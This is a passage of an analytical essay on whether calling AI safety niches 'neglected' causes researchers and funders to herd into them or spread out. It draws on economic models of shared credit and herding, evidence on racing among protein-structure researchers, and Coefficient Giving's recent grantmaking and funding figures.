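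Withdrawing the label "neglected" mainly benefits people who would otherwise have joined the niche, and they don't know they would benefit. Whoever announces that a niche is full may annoy everyone in it. Some organisations revise their own claims. For example, 80,000 Hours updates its problem profiles, and Coefficient Giving re-examines its funds. But nobody is responsible for correcting the many posts and proposals that repeated the claim that a niche was neglected.

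Funders with a great deal of money still often use the word "neglected". According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Astralis Foundation, which plans to reach around $100 million this year, funds "neglected work" on making advanced AI secure and beneficial. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving described its goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems". In August alone, it had committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. Both funders may be right, since a fast-growing field can still contain problems that almost nobody works on. But when so many funders use the word, a newcomer learns little from it about any particular niche.

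Small niches can also be attractive for social reasons. Issawiki's *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021), an entry on a personal wiki, laments that AI safety has gone from a volunteer effort to a professional, prestigious field. A "scenius" is a small creative scene whose members spur one another on. The writer wonders whether to leave AI safety to the "prestige-seekers" or to start a small sub-field within it. Someone drawn to such a sub-field mainly by the company could still describe it as neglected.

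Coefficient Giving's call for founders, Project Tailwind, is a recent public signal about where more work is needed. Launched on 9 September 2026, it offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million to people who start ambitious AI safety initiatives, and it comes with a list of ideas that grantmakers have endorsed. The page that introduces the call, *Project Tailwind*, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". But the page with the list, *Build something important*, explains that other people may already be working on a listed problem, and that listing it means only that the funder wants to support more work, including by existing teams. Someone who remembered only the first page could easily assume that nobody was working on the listed problems.

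Coefficient Giving has taken some precautions against duplication. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the call strongly recommends that founders talk to people who might already be working on an idea, and says that joining an existing organisation is sometimes better. Coefficient Giving also invites ideas that aren't on the list. But as with other calls for proposals, applicants can't see who else is applying, and Coefficient Giving does not expect to reply to every submission.

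There is no good reason yet to think that Tailwind has caused herding. The call has been open for less than three months, and Coefficient Giving said it didn't know how much interest to expect. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of proposals for each listed idea with the number of teams that idea could usefully support.

### Competing for a share of the credit

People can crowd together just because each cares about personal reward, even if they copy nobody and know exactly who else is working on what. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show why in *On the Direction of Innovation*, starting with an example in which two researchers choose between two problems.

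To put numbers on it, let problem H be worth 150 and problem L be worth 100. One researcher has a 50% chance of solving either problem. Two researchers on the same problem have a 75% chance, because sometimes both succeed and one of the successes is redundant. If both work on H, they can expect to produce

0.75 × 150 = 112.5

If they split up, they can expect

0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125

So they should split up. But if they share the reward for H equally, each expects 56.25 from H and 50 from L, so both choose H. The researcher who joins second adds only 37.5 to the total. The other 18.75 of her reward comes from her colleague, whose expected reward falls from 75 to 56.25.

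More generally, let p be the chance that one researcher succeeds and q the chance that two do, and let z be the value of a problem. Both researchers should work on H only if

(q − p)·z_H ≥ p·z_L

but both will choose it if

½q·z_H ≥ p·z_L

Two researchers are less than twice as likely to succeed as one, so ½q is larger than q − p and the second condition is easier to meet. In the example, both researchers will work on H once it is worth about 133, even though both should do so only if it is worth at least 200.

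Hopenhayn and Squintani extend this to many problems and a fixed number of researchers, so too many researchers on one problem means too few on another. Researchers keep joining the attractive problems until the average reward is the same across problems. Their combined effort ends up worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone tackles.

Crowding creates two further kinds of waste over time. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else who was working on it has to retrain for another, and newcomers ignore this effect of their own success. Competitors also rush valuable problems that could have waited. Rushing may be less wasteful in AI risk, where a solution that arrives after the danger is of little use. And crowding isn't always wasteful. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that if researchers could switch problems without losing anything and never duplicated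 one another's work, it would be best to put everyone on the most valuable problem and then move them all to the next.

The crowded problems in this model are those with the highest expected return per researcher, which are not necessarily the most important. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that they may be incremental improvements in an area where success comes easily. An important but very difficult problem can therefore stay short of researchers.

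Someone who cared only about results would avoid the mistake. If she learned that a colleague was already working on H, she would choose L, where she could add 50, over H, where she could add only 37.5. This is how the neglectedness rule works when people apply it properly. On the shared-rule account, crowding happens because people follow this rule without seeing one another's choices, whereas on the credit account they can see those choices but follow a different rule.

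In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2022) ask whether a community could fix this by allocating credit differently. In their model, people choose among projects of varying importance and difficulty and compete for credit with everyone who picks the same one. The natural system, which gives more credit to more important projects and divides each project's credit equally among those who succeed, generally leads to a poor choice of projects. But some unfair systems lead people who care only about credit to make the best choices for the community. These systems give some projects more credit than their importance warrants, and some people more than they contributed.

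In the two-researcher example, if the community cuts the credit for H from 150 to 130, each of two researchers on H can expect only 48.75, so one of them will move to L. Favouritism also moves one researcher to L. If one researcher gets all the credit for H whenever both succeed, the other can expect only 37.5 from H, which is exactly what she would add to the expected value of the work on H, so she chooses L.

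This suggests that the label "neglected" may be useful. If it gives small niches extra prestige, it could attract ambitious people away from crowded ones, whatever their motives. But the prestige would have to fade as a niche filled up, which is unlikely if nobody withdraws the label.

### What racing does to the work

Competition for credit can lower the quality of research as well as misdirect it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as the resolution of the experimental data, so the quality of the work can be measured separately from its importance.

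Hill and Stein used facts scientists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. They treated this prediction as the project's potential. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

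Hill and Stein tested whether high-potential proteins have lower-quality structures simply because they are harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity made little difference to the link between potential and quality. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, whose federally funded scientists are assigned to cover a wide variety of proteins and seem to care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link was weaker in their work, as one would expect if racing partly caused it.

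Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how promising a project seemed and how much competition it faced. Researchers expected more competition on promising projects, and worked faster with fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which typically cost $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on this work since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty in the cost per structure.

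The result probably applies to only part of AI risk research. A protein has one structure, which one team can publish first, but two teams studying how AI might concentrate power are unlikely to write the same paper. Racing seems more likely in niches with a well-defined target, such as demonstrating a particular failure in a newly released model. Even in structural biology, a rise of 4 percentage points, or 60%, implies that only about one in ten of the most promising projects had a measured rival.

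### Staying with what works

Some niches may fill up simply because people find it easier to stay in them. Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), which compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when human overseers can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He soon has modest but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's work makes humanity safer, but easy to see that he is making progress on something.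 When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Small differences in how long people stay can have large effects. Suppose 20 people a year start on a hard problem and 20 on an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem leave but only a tenth of those on the easy one. When the fifth group of newcomers arrives, about 39 people are working on the hard problem and 82 on the easy one, although the same number chose each. The hard problem now looks neglected, so new people will keep trying it, but the shortage is of people who can make progress on it. We can't tell from a count of current workers whether nobody has tried a problem or many people have tried and abandoned it.

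Wentworth thinks a similar process operates inside AI companies. For example, a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly might hear from two safety thinkers and adopt the views of the one whose ideas are easier to reconcile with racing. Wentworth also describes newcomers who see the hardest part of a problem, don't know how to start, turn to something easier and justify the choice later. Wentworth partly blames recruitment through effective altruism student groups for this, and would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community.

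The post drew sharply different reviews when LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, looked back at its 2024 posts. A hostile reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, and that the post is mostly a complaint about other researchers' taste. This reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and repeated commenter Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching and the criticism of recruitment insightful, but doubted that alignment should be a field aimed at solving one big problem, and thought that people could do great work by following well-developed curiosity.

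The disagreement is about what Bob's early results show. If such results usually lead to something that makes AI safer, Bob is right to stay, and his problem would also score well for solvability, one of the three factors in the 80,000 Hours formula. If they show only that his problem is easy to publish on, funders are rewarding the wrong thing. Wentworth mostly assumes the second view and links to arguments for it elsewhere, but concedes that the selection process would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. His post therefore plausibly explains how people could end up in the wrong niches, but gives little evidence that they have.

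### Institutions that outlast their reasons

Organisations can also keep a niche growing after the original case for it has weakened. Public choice theory, a branch of economics, assumes that officials have their own interests and are not impartial servants of the public. Applied to effective altruism, it suggests that the movement's aim of judging impartially where resources do the most good can conflict with the interests of its organisations, which have staff, donors and reputations.

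The conflict hardly mattered when the movement was small, because its members could join a cause without making it much less neglected. A large movement can crowd a cause just by recommending it. By its own reasoning, the movement should then look elsewhere, but many of its most capable members have already built careers in the cause. They know the arguments for its importance in detail, spend their days with people who accept them, and would lose a lot by changing their minds. Even if they are sincere, they can be slow to notice that the next person would do more good elsewhere.

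One proposed solution is for effective altruism to focus on raising and distributing money and to pay whoever is best qualified to do the work, since donors can leave a niche more easily than specialists can. Others object that ambitious projects need people who share their aims, because the success of such projects is hard to measure. People also get better at their work by staying in one field, so a movement whose members switched fields whenever the rankings changed would have few experts. Changing who does the work also wouldn't remove all the pressure to stay in a niche, since funders may still hesitate to withdraw from organisations that depend on them.

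This kind of inertia is hard to tell from good judgement. If a cause becomes ten times as important while its resources grow fivefold, the next dollar does twice as much good as before, even though the cause is less neglected. Coefficient Giving defends its expansion in roughly this way, arguing that transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected. 80,000 Hours has also announced that AI safety has become less neglected, which an organisation that was only protecting its causes would be unlikely to do. But the niches it suggests instead are close enough to AI safety that many of its readers' skills and contacts would remain useful.

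### What a published headcount would show

Publishing the number of people already working in a niche, preferably including those in training, would help distinguish the shared-rule account from its rival. If people crowd in because they want to go where few others are and can't see others doing the same, entry should slow once the published number approaches what the niche can use.

People who are copying others should react differently to a headcount. It contains no new evidence about whether the work is good, but they may treat a large number as a further recommendation. People who choose work because it is easy have no reason to react. Those who want credit should slow down eventually, because more rivals mean a smaller share of the credit for each, but only after the niche has passed its best size. In the example from Hopenhayn and Squintani, the second researcher knows that H is taken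 and joins anyway.

The headcount would have to appear on its own, without the opinions about the quality of the work that landscape reports often include. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a little public evidence about quality can end a cascade, so if entry slowed after a critical report, nobody could tell whether readers had reacted to the crowding or to the criticism.

A training programme could cheaply test whether applicants really choose niches because those niches are neglected. It could ask applicants which niche they want to enter and why, then show a randomly chosen half of them the current headcounts and let everyone choose again. If neglect is a real reason, the applicants who gave it should be the most likely to leave a niche that turns out to be crowded.

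## The case that informed funders even out the returns

If people enter a niche because it is neglected, herding should correct itself. Each new grant or researcher makes the niche less neglected, so anyone who tracks these additions will eventually see that they could do more good elsewhere and leave.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, seems to have left biosecurity because the field had become less neglected. GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013) reports that Sloan closed its biosecurity programme after a large rise in government funding. The US government was spending about $50 million a year on biodefence when the programme began in 2000, and it budgeted $1.09 billion for 2010. GiveWell was not persuaded that Sloan had caused the increase.

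Many foundation staff had also told GiveWell that they were drawn to areas they saw as neglected. GiveWell concluded that finding a promising area that everyone had ignored was nearly impossible, although nobody was surveying philanthropy as a whole. If so, other funders may already have taken the best opportunities in a niche that looks neglected.

### Two niches with equal returns

The forum post that disputed Open Philanthropy's preference for less popular causes turns this idea into a model. It uses the logarithmic curve, but splits the importance and tractability of a niche into a part that a newcomer can see, s, and a part that she can't, u. The value of the work is then

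V = (s + u)·ln(r)

and the value of the next dollar is

dV/dr = (s + u)/r

Suppose the existing funders all have the same values and know the true size of s + u. They move money whenever a dollar would do more good in another niche, and stop only when the next dollar would do equal good in every niche they fund.

For example, funders might have $12 million to divide between two niches, where s + u is 10 in the first and 2 in the second. If they put $6 million in each, more money would do good at a rate of about 1.7 per million in the first niche and 0.3 in the second. So they shift money to the first until it has $10 million and the second has $2 million. Both rates are then 1, since 10/10 = 2/2. Extra money would do no more good in the second niche than in the first, even though the second has only a fifth as much funding.

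A newcomer with $1 million would even do slightly worse in the smaller niche, because returns diminish faster there. She would add 2·ln(3/2), or about 0.81, in that niche, compared with 10·ln(11/10), or about 0.95, in the larger one. Ten such newcomers would add about 3.6 if they all chose the smaller niche, but about 7.3 if they divided their money in the same proportions as the existing funders.

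Niches with no money at all are worse still in this model. Suppose the first $1 million in a third niche would add only 0.5. Nobody funds it, because the same money adds 0.95 in the largest niche. Among funded niches, then, neglectedness tells a newcomer nothing about the value of the next dollar, and once she includes the empty ones, the most neglected niches are the worst. (The logarithmic curve can't represent an empty niche, since it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. The argument needs only a finite value for the first million.)

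Defenders of the rule can reply that funding isn't meant to be the only criterion, since the ITN framework favours the less-funded of two niches that are similar in importance and tractability. But the newcomer has to judge that similarity herself, and the existing funders may know something she doesn't. Suppose she thinks the two niches are equally good and scores each 6.

| | Larger niche | Smaller niche |
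|---|---|---|
| Money already there | $10m | $2m |
| Newcomer's score (s) | 6 | 6 |
| Value per extra $1m, by her score | 0.6 | 3 |
| True score (s + u) | 10 | 2 |
| True value per extra $1m | 1 | 1 |

She thinks the smaller niche is five times as cost-effective, when the two are equal, because she ignored what she could have inferred about u from the existing funding.

Real funders have imperfect information and different values, so the correction should usually be partial. If the true scores were 8 and 4, the next dollar would do 2.5 times as much good in the smaller niche. Neglectedness would still be a useful clue, though only half as strong as she had thought. In the 80,000 Hours formula, the correction would appear as a lower solvability score for more neglected problems. Yet 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem on its list, according to the post.

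### What an empty niche tells a newcomer

A niche can be empty because nobody has thought of it, or because several capable people investigated it and decided against it, and a newcomer who sees only that it is empty can't tell which. Suppose the newcomer initially gives the niche a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and anyone who investigates it would enter 40% of the time if it were worthwhile and 10% of the time if it were not. If nobody has looked, the chance is still 50%. If one person looked and stayed out, it falls to 40%. If five people looked independently and all stayed out, it falls to about 12%.

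Someone who treats every empty niche as an opportunity will therefore keep entering niches that better-informed people have rejected. If many newcomers do this, they will herd into poor niches because few people work there.

Funders can just as easily read too much into an empty niche. If four of the five people stayed out only because the first one did, as in Banerjee's restaurant example, their absence is no further evidence against the niche. One reader of the forum post also pointed out that many experts have usually looked at a cheap stock, whereas in a market as small as effective altruism, a lack of funding may mean that almost nobody has looked. That seems especially likely for an AI risk niche that someone named only last year.

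A niche that looks empty sometimes already has funders. In 2012 GiveWell became interested in meta-research, the study of how to improve research itself, and could not identify any major foundation working on it. When it looked more closely, it found several interested funders. Others were paying for similar projects as part of their support for a particular scientific field, without calling the work meta-research.

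GiveWell thought some causes were extremely underfunded relative to others, and that very few donors chose causes strategically. *How efficient is the charitable market*, a reply to GiveWell, guesses that charity is far less efficient than finance. GiveWell also observed that one or two unusual major funders can turn an underfunded cause into an overfunded one. A cause that sounds strange or technical is therefore not necessarily neglected, and GiveWell saw no substitute for finding out who is working on it.

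According to *Market efficiency of philanthropy*, giving becomes more efficient as a larger share of donors correctly identify underfunded work. That holds only if donors can see one another's gifts. Otherwise more of them fill the same gap, as in the earlier example of ten funders.

### Neglect for reasons unrelated to impact

The forum post suggests that a better way to search is to look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the next dollar would do. The clearest such reason is a difference in values.

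80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) calculates how much such a difference is worth. Suppose society has balanced its spending, so that K units of some good X cost the same as a basket of other things that society values just as highly. A donor who cares K times as much about X as society does values a single unit as highly as the whole basket, so buying K units instead of the basket gets her K times as much of what she values for the same price. In the two-niche example, a donor who cares ten times as much about the smaller niche would score it 20 instead of 2. Her next dollar would then do good at a rate of 10 per million there, compared with 1 per million in the larger niche.

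The argument has limits that matter for AI risk. K should compare the donor with the *marginal* funder of X, the person who cares least about X but still thinks it worth funding. For the welfare of AI systems, that means comparing her with the people who fund it, not with the general public, most of whom may care little about it. A newcomer from effective altruism may have much the same values as those funders, in which case her K is close to 1 and she has no special advantage.

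The argument also applies only to opportunities that society already funds or nearly funds. 80,000 Hours warns that an opportunity nobody seriously considers could be arbitrarily bad. Even a donor with unusual values therefore has better grounds for expanding a small niche than for entering an empty one. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Karnofsky added that a donor has some reason to doubt her values if an opportunity looks wonderful only because those values differ from everyone else's.

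Social pressure is another possible reason for neglect. *Neglectedness is not enough* observes that people can spend a career failing to solve a hard part of climate change and still be respected, but that this is much harder with a problem few others take seriously. Someone who can tolerate looking foolish may have an advantage in such a niche, at least until it becomes respectable.

### Chemists competing for a prize

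Philosophers of science have asked whether researchers who care only about credit might still spread out. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the community fails if crystallography doesn't work.

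In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people is

p·(1 − e^(−cn))

where p is its chance of success with unlimited effort and c is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number of chemists to assign to the better method, out of N, is

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2c

Now suppose the chemists want only to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. They switch methods until the chance of winning per person is about the same in both. If both methods respond quickly enough, this happens when the number using the better method is about

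N·p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

With 30 chemists, c = 0.5, and p = 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, 20 prize-seekers choose crystallography and 10 choose model-building. The best split is about 16 and 14. This slight crowding into the favourite, which Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of shared credit would predict, lowers the chance of finding the structure by at most 0.2 percentage points. The chance is still about 90%, compared with 60% if everyone uses crystallography.

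*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) applies similar reasoning to science's custom of crediting whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens argues that this custom distributes researchers efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. Scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against the chance that a rival within it will succeed before them, so some choose less promising programmes with fewer rivals. If a similar custom operated in AI risk, ambitious people would leave crowded niches out of self-interest.

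This works only if coming second brings a smaller reward than coming first. If everyone using the winning method received the full prize, all 30 chemists would choose crystallography. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes Hill and Stein's analysis of more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures, in which the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish and received 21% fewer citations over five years. Rivals therefore deter people from a project less than they would if the winner took the whole prize.

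Credit also does not always go to whoever was first. Schneider and Rubin, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, describe how James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published a special case of it in the same journal. The model now bears Schelling's name, partly because he wrote a book that reached a wider audience. A researcher who moves to an obscure niche risks losing credit in the same way if someone better known arrives later. Strevens has since acknowledged, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), that the custom of crediting whoever was first can fail and leave a programme with far more researchers than it should have.

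A more serious problem is that each chemist needs to know what all the others are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a hard one that needed more people. The simulation rewarded each scientist for what she added to a project's chance of success, so she behaved much like someone who sincerely applies the neglectedness rule. The scientists chose one at a time in random order and reconsidered over ten rounds.

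When the simulated scientists could all see each other, they divided themselves well, with most on the hard project. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see only those within a certain distance. Once each could see only about 185 others (estimating from the size of the simulated space), most chose the easy project. When each could see fewer than about 60, nobody worked on the hard one. Scientists undercounted the people already on the easy project and so overestimated how much they would add by joining it.

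In these simulations, moderate errors about how hard the projects were mattered much less than missing information about other people's choices. When scientists could see everyone's choices but had different estimates of the difficulty, between 1% and 12% of the 500 ended up on the wrong project, nearly always the easy one.

### How well the correction works in a new niche

Informed funders can even out the returns only if they have broadly similar values, can see one another's commitments and can adjust quickly. Funders in a new AI risk niche probably do have similar values, at least those connected to effective altruism, who tend to accept similar arguments about what matters. But they probably can't see one another's commitments. Similar values then make matters worse, because funders who want the same things and don't know what others have committed are the most likely to overfund the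 niche.

Funders who make short grants can move their money faster than researchers can change fields. Kitcher notes that the difficulty of retraining may stop scientists from spreading themselves well across fields. Returns will therefore probably even out sooner for funding than for careers, and sooner in an established niche with published headcounts than in a newly named one.

A newcomer can learn more about an empty niche by asking funders whether they have considered it and, if so, why they declined. GiveWell makes this easier for charities by listing the ones it examined and decided against. If AI risk funders keep their refusals private, outsiders can't tell whether five funders have rejected a niche or none has considered it.

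## The case that new niches need a crowd

A funder may also turn down an empty niche because a single grant would achieve almost nothing, even if ten would achieve a great deal. The overshoot examples assumed that the first dollar in a niche does the most good and each later dollar does less. If a niche instead needs a minimum number of people before it produces anything, a sudden rush of entrants may be the only way to get it started. People who welcome such rushes also point out that AI risk work is still tiny compared with AI development, so overcrowding seems a long way off.

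### Starting from nothing

Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, describes finding problems in animal welfare that almost nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Šimčikas first saw this neglect as an advantage, but later decided it was also a disadvantage because of the extra work of getting started. The first people to work on a problem have to build the knowledge themselves. They usually need to start an organisation where everyone is a beginner and nobody can mentor the others, and they have to make donors care about a problem they have never heard of. Someone who funds a familiar project, such as a suicide hotline, avoids nearly all of this because experienced organisations can use the money straight away.

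A newly named AI risk niche takes similar work to start, and funders do some of it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving's staff sometimes create a grantee from scratch by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping set up the project. This takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or assessing an application.

A niche is easier to start when newcomers can borrow from a neighbouring field. One reader suggested that animal advocates could reuse their experience of corporate campaigns to help baitfish. Šimčikas replied that such campaigns work on companies whose customers care about animals, and that baitfish sellers don't have such customers, but that experience of lobbying legislators would carry over. By the same reasoning, a new branch of interpretability should be much easier to start than a niche that needs skills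 nobody in AI risk has yet.

The 80,000 Hours formula works poorly here because any addition to a niche with no resources is an infinite percentage increase. One commenter proposed calculating the increase for an investment of a particular size instead of a single dollar. A small investment in a new niche would then score low for solvability, because setup costs would use it up, while a large one might score well. Whether the niche was worth entering would depend on how much was invested at once.

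Whoever pays the setup costs also benefits everyone who comes later and gets nothing in return, so too few researchers may be willing to go first. Shared credit has the opposite effect in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, where it draws too many researchers to a problem.

Šimčikas considers this only a minor argument against working on new problems, since what people learn about a problem can be worth more than the setup costs. Šimčikas also warns against dismissing a problem because the first project would have no direct impact.

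### Ten donors and ten niches

Suppose a niche produces nothing until it has $3 million, and ten donors have $0.5 million each. If each donor picks a different niche, they achieve nothing. If they all pick the same niche, it receives $5 million and passes the $3 million threshold.

They are unlikely to do this by chance. At least six of the ten must pick the same niche, and if they choose among ten niches at random, that happens about once in 700 attempts. With only two niches, it happens about three times in four. The neglectedness rule makes agreement even less likely, because a donor who sees that a niche already has one supporter will choose an empty one instead.

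The table shows how many of the ten niches clear the threshold as more donors arrive.

| Total money | Spread evenly over ten niches | All in one niche | One niche filled at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $15m | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| $27m | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| $30m | 10 | 1 | 10 |

So a crowd in one niche beats an even spread until there is enough money for all ten. But once there is enough for two, filling niches one at a time does better than putting all the money into one, and an even spread does as well as filling them in turn only at $30 million.

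Real niches rarely have such a sharp threshold, and a lone researcher may write the paper that persuades others to join. Donors also don't know where the threshold is. Another commenter on Šimčikas's post pointed out that returns could stay almost flat up to an extraordinarily large investment. A niche that needs slightly more money and one that will never work have both produced no results so far, so supporters of either can say that it just needs more people.

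In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (2014), Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi tested how people fund projects that need a minimum amount to succeed. Volunteers in groups of four each received 55 tokens in each of 12 rounds. They could keep their tokens or put them into shared projects, without knowing what the others were doing. A project paid the whole group if it received at least 132 tokens, 60% of the group's total. Otherwise the contributors lost what they had put in.

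| Projects on offer | How often a group reached a threshold | Average contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 37.4 |
| Four identical | 48% | 28.3 |
| Four identical, one featured at random | 63% | 30.2 |
| Four, one better than the rest | 81% | 36.2 |
| Four, one worse than the rest | 38% | 27.2 |

With four identical projects, people spread their tokens around and gave fewer. Featuring one project at random seemed to help, though with only 12 groups in each version, most differences in giving were not statistically significant. In the last version, groups would have earned more if everyone had chosen the slightly worse project, which stood out, but they mostly chose among the three better ones and struggled to agree on one.

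A list of neglected niches could therefore do good even if its author chose them somewhat arbitrarily, because donors could use it to see where others were likely to go. This kind of bunching made players worse off in the minority game, and it does harm when a niche is already full, but it helps when a niche is short of its threshold. The list would also need to be short. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals covered 21 research areas, which gave applicants much less of a focal point than a single featured topic would have.

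### Whether research gains from size

Some evidence suggests that research groups need a minimum size. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, found that a group's quality depends less on the average calibre of its members than on how they interact. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) distinguishes two critical sizes. Groups below the lower size are vulnerable in the long run, and groups above the upper size gain less quality from further growth. Extra support therefore helps medium-sized groups most, which is a reason to build up a small team but not to enlarge it indefinitely.

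*Academic research groups* (2015), which uses the same model, puts the lower threshold at only one or two people for one subject and notes that some small groups do as well as large ones. It also considers the possibility that good groups attract people and money, which would make size partly a result of quality.

Whole fields gain little productivity from size. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (2017) compares the number of authors with the number of papers in physics, mathematics and economics. In one of its estimates, the number of papers rises with the number of authors to the power of 1.091, so a field with twice as many authors produces about 7% more papers per author. For patents in cities, the exponent is 1.27, so a city with twice the population produces about 21% more patents per resident. The 7% gain in papers disappears if each author counts once for every paper they appear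 on, which suggests that people in larger fields have longer publication lists because they share more papers.

These studies cover established subjects, and papers are a poor measure of risk reduction. The studies therefore don't show whether a niche with five people needs a large initial investment.

Political work may benefit more from having many supporters. *Neglectedness is overrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that supporters of a cause can attract others, just as each additional protester makes a demonstration more powerful. It speculates that neglectedness is an advantage for charitable donations but a disadvantage for political action. A commenter replied that time and money are still finite, so anyone joining a popular cause needs a specific reason to think they would speed it up. For AI risk, the argument applies better to a campaign for legislation than to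 laboratory research.

### A funder that tripled its grants

The strongest evidence that AI safety can absorb rapid growth comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, whose grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, who had joined the team a year earlier, wrote that its headcount and number of grants had both roughly tripled, and that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

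If returns were logarithmic and these grants were the field's only funding, this growth would have cut the value of the next dollar to about 29% of what it was. Even with η = 0.375, it would have fallen to about 63%.

Mendel attributes the steady returns to how grantmakers spend their time. Besides choosing among applications, they describe projects they would like to fund, pitch ideas to researchers and encourage applicants to be more ambitious. For example, a researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel made a $1 million grant to start something larger, and the recipients later founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software is correct. In this account, good opportunities increase with the number of people looking for them.

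Two other explanations are possible. The team may have started with a backlog. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, because it had too few people to assess them. Mendel's team still had only three grant investigators in late 2025, so tripling may have meant adding two. If $40 million was far below what the team could have spent well, returns could hold steady for a while and fall later. The work itself may also have become more valuable. Coefficient Giving has said that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. In that case, returns would have fallen without those advances.

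Mendel made this judgement in a post recruiting grantmakers. He was well placed to make it, since he saw the proposals and talked to the researchers. But he was assessing his own team's choices, gave no figures for impact, and wrote before most of the 2025 grants could have produced results. His claim also covers only one team. Coefficient Giving's wider portfolio of technical safety, security and field-building roughly doubled over the same period, from $168 million to $351 million.

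### How small the field is

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving argues that other donors should join it in funding the field. Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, declines to fund some promising opportunities, including certain conservative policy groups. Many policy organisations also need donors who suit their political or national setting, and don't want to depend on one foundation. Independent funders can support projects that Coefficient Giving has missed. The field is also small. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, and Coefficient Giving estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024.

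Most of these arguments support bringing in different funders, who would put money where Good Ventures does not. This is partly why Coefficient Giving thinks outside donors can get more for their money at the margin than it can. Only the comparison with climate change suggests that more money for the same opportunities would be welcome.

Other comparisons make AI safety look smaller still. In the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of Manifund said that spending on AI was 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety. *The non EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* describes an economic model by Jones in which even a selfish person with no concern for future generations would want society to spend at least 1.8% of GDP on AI safety, which is more than $500 billion a year for the United States. The optimal share averaged about 8% across the model's simulations.

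Some people in effective altruism judge whether AI safety is neglected by comparing it with the response to climate change. They would stop calling AI safety neglected when governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, tens of thousands of people worked on strategy and law, and many more contributed through ordinary jobs without thinking of themselves as altruists.

A donor choosing between causes might stop much sooner. Suppose AI safety rates ten times as high, on importance and tractability combined, as preventing engineered pandemics, which receives $1 billion a year. On the a/r rule, the next dollar does as much good in either cause once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. The donor would then have no reason to prefer AI safety, even if it had only a fraction of what it needed.

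A large shortfall also doesn't mean that the field could use the money well now. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for $1–50 billion a year over two or three years. But it argues that higher salaries and faster-growing organisations could not absorb the money quickly enough, and that funders would have to pay for AI systems to do much of the work.

### Overfull niches in a small field

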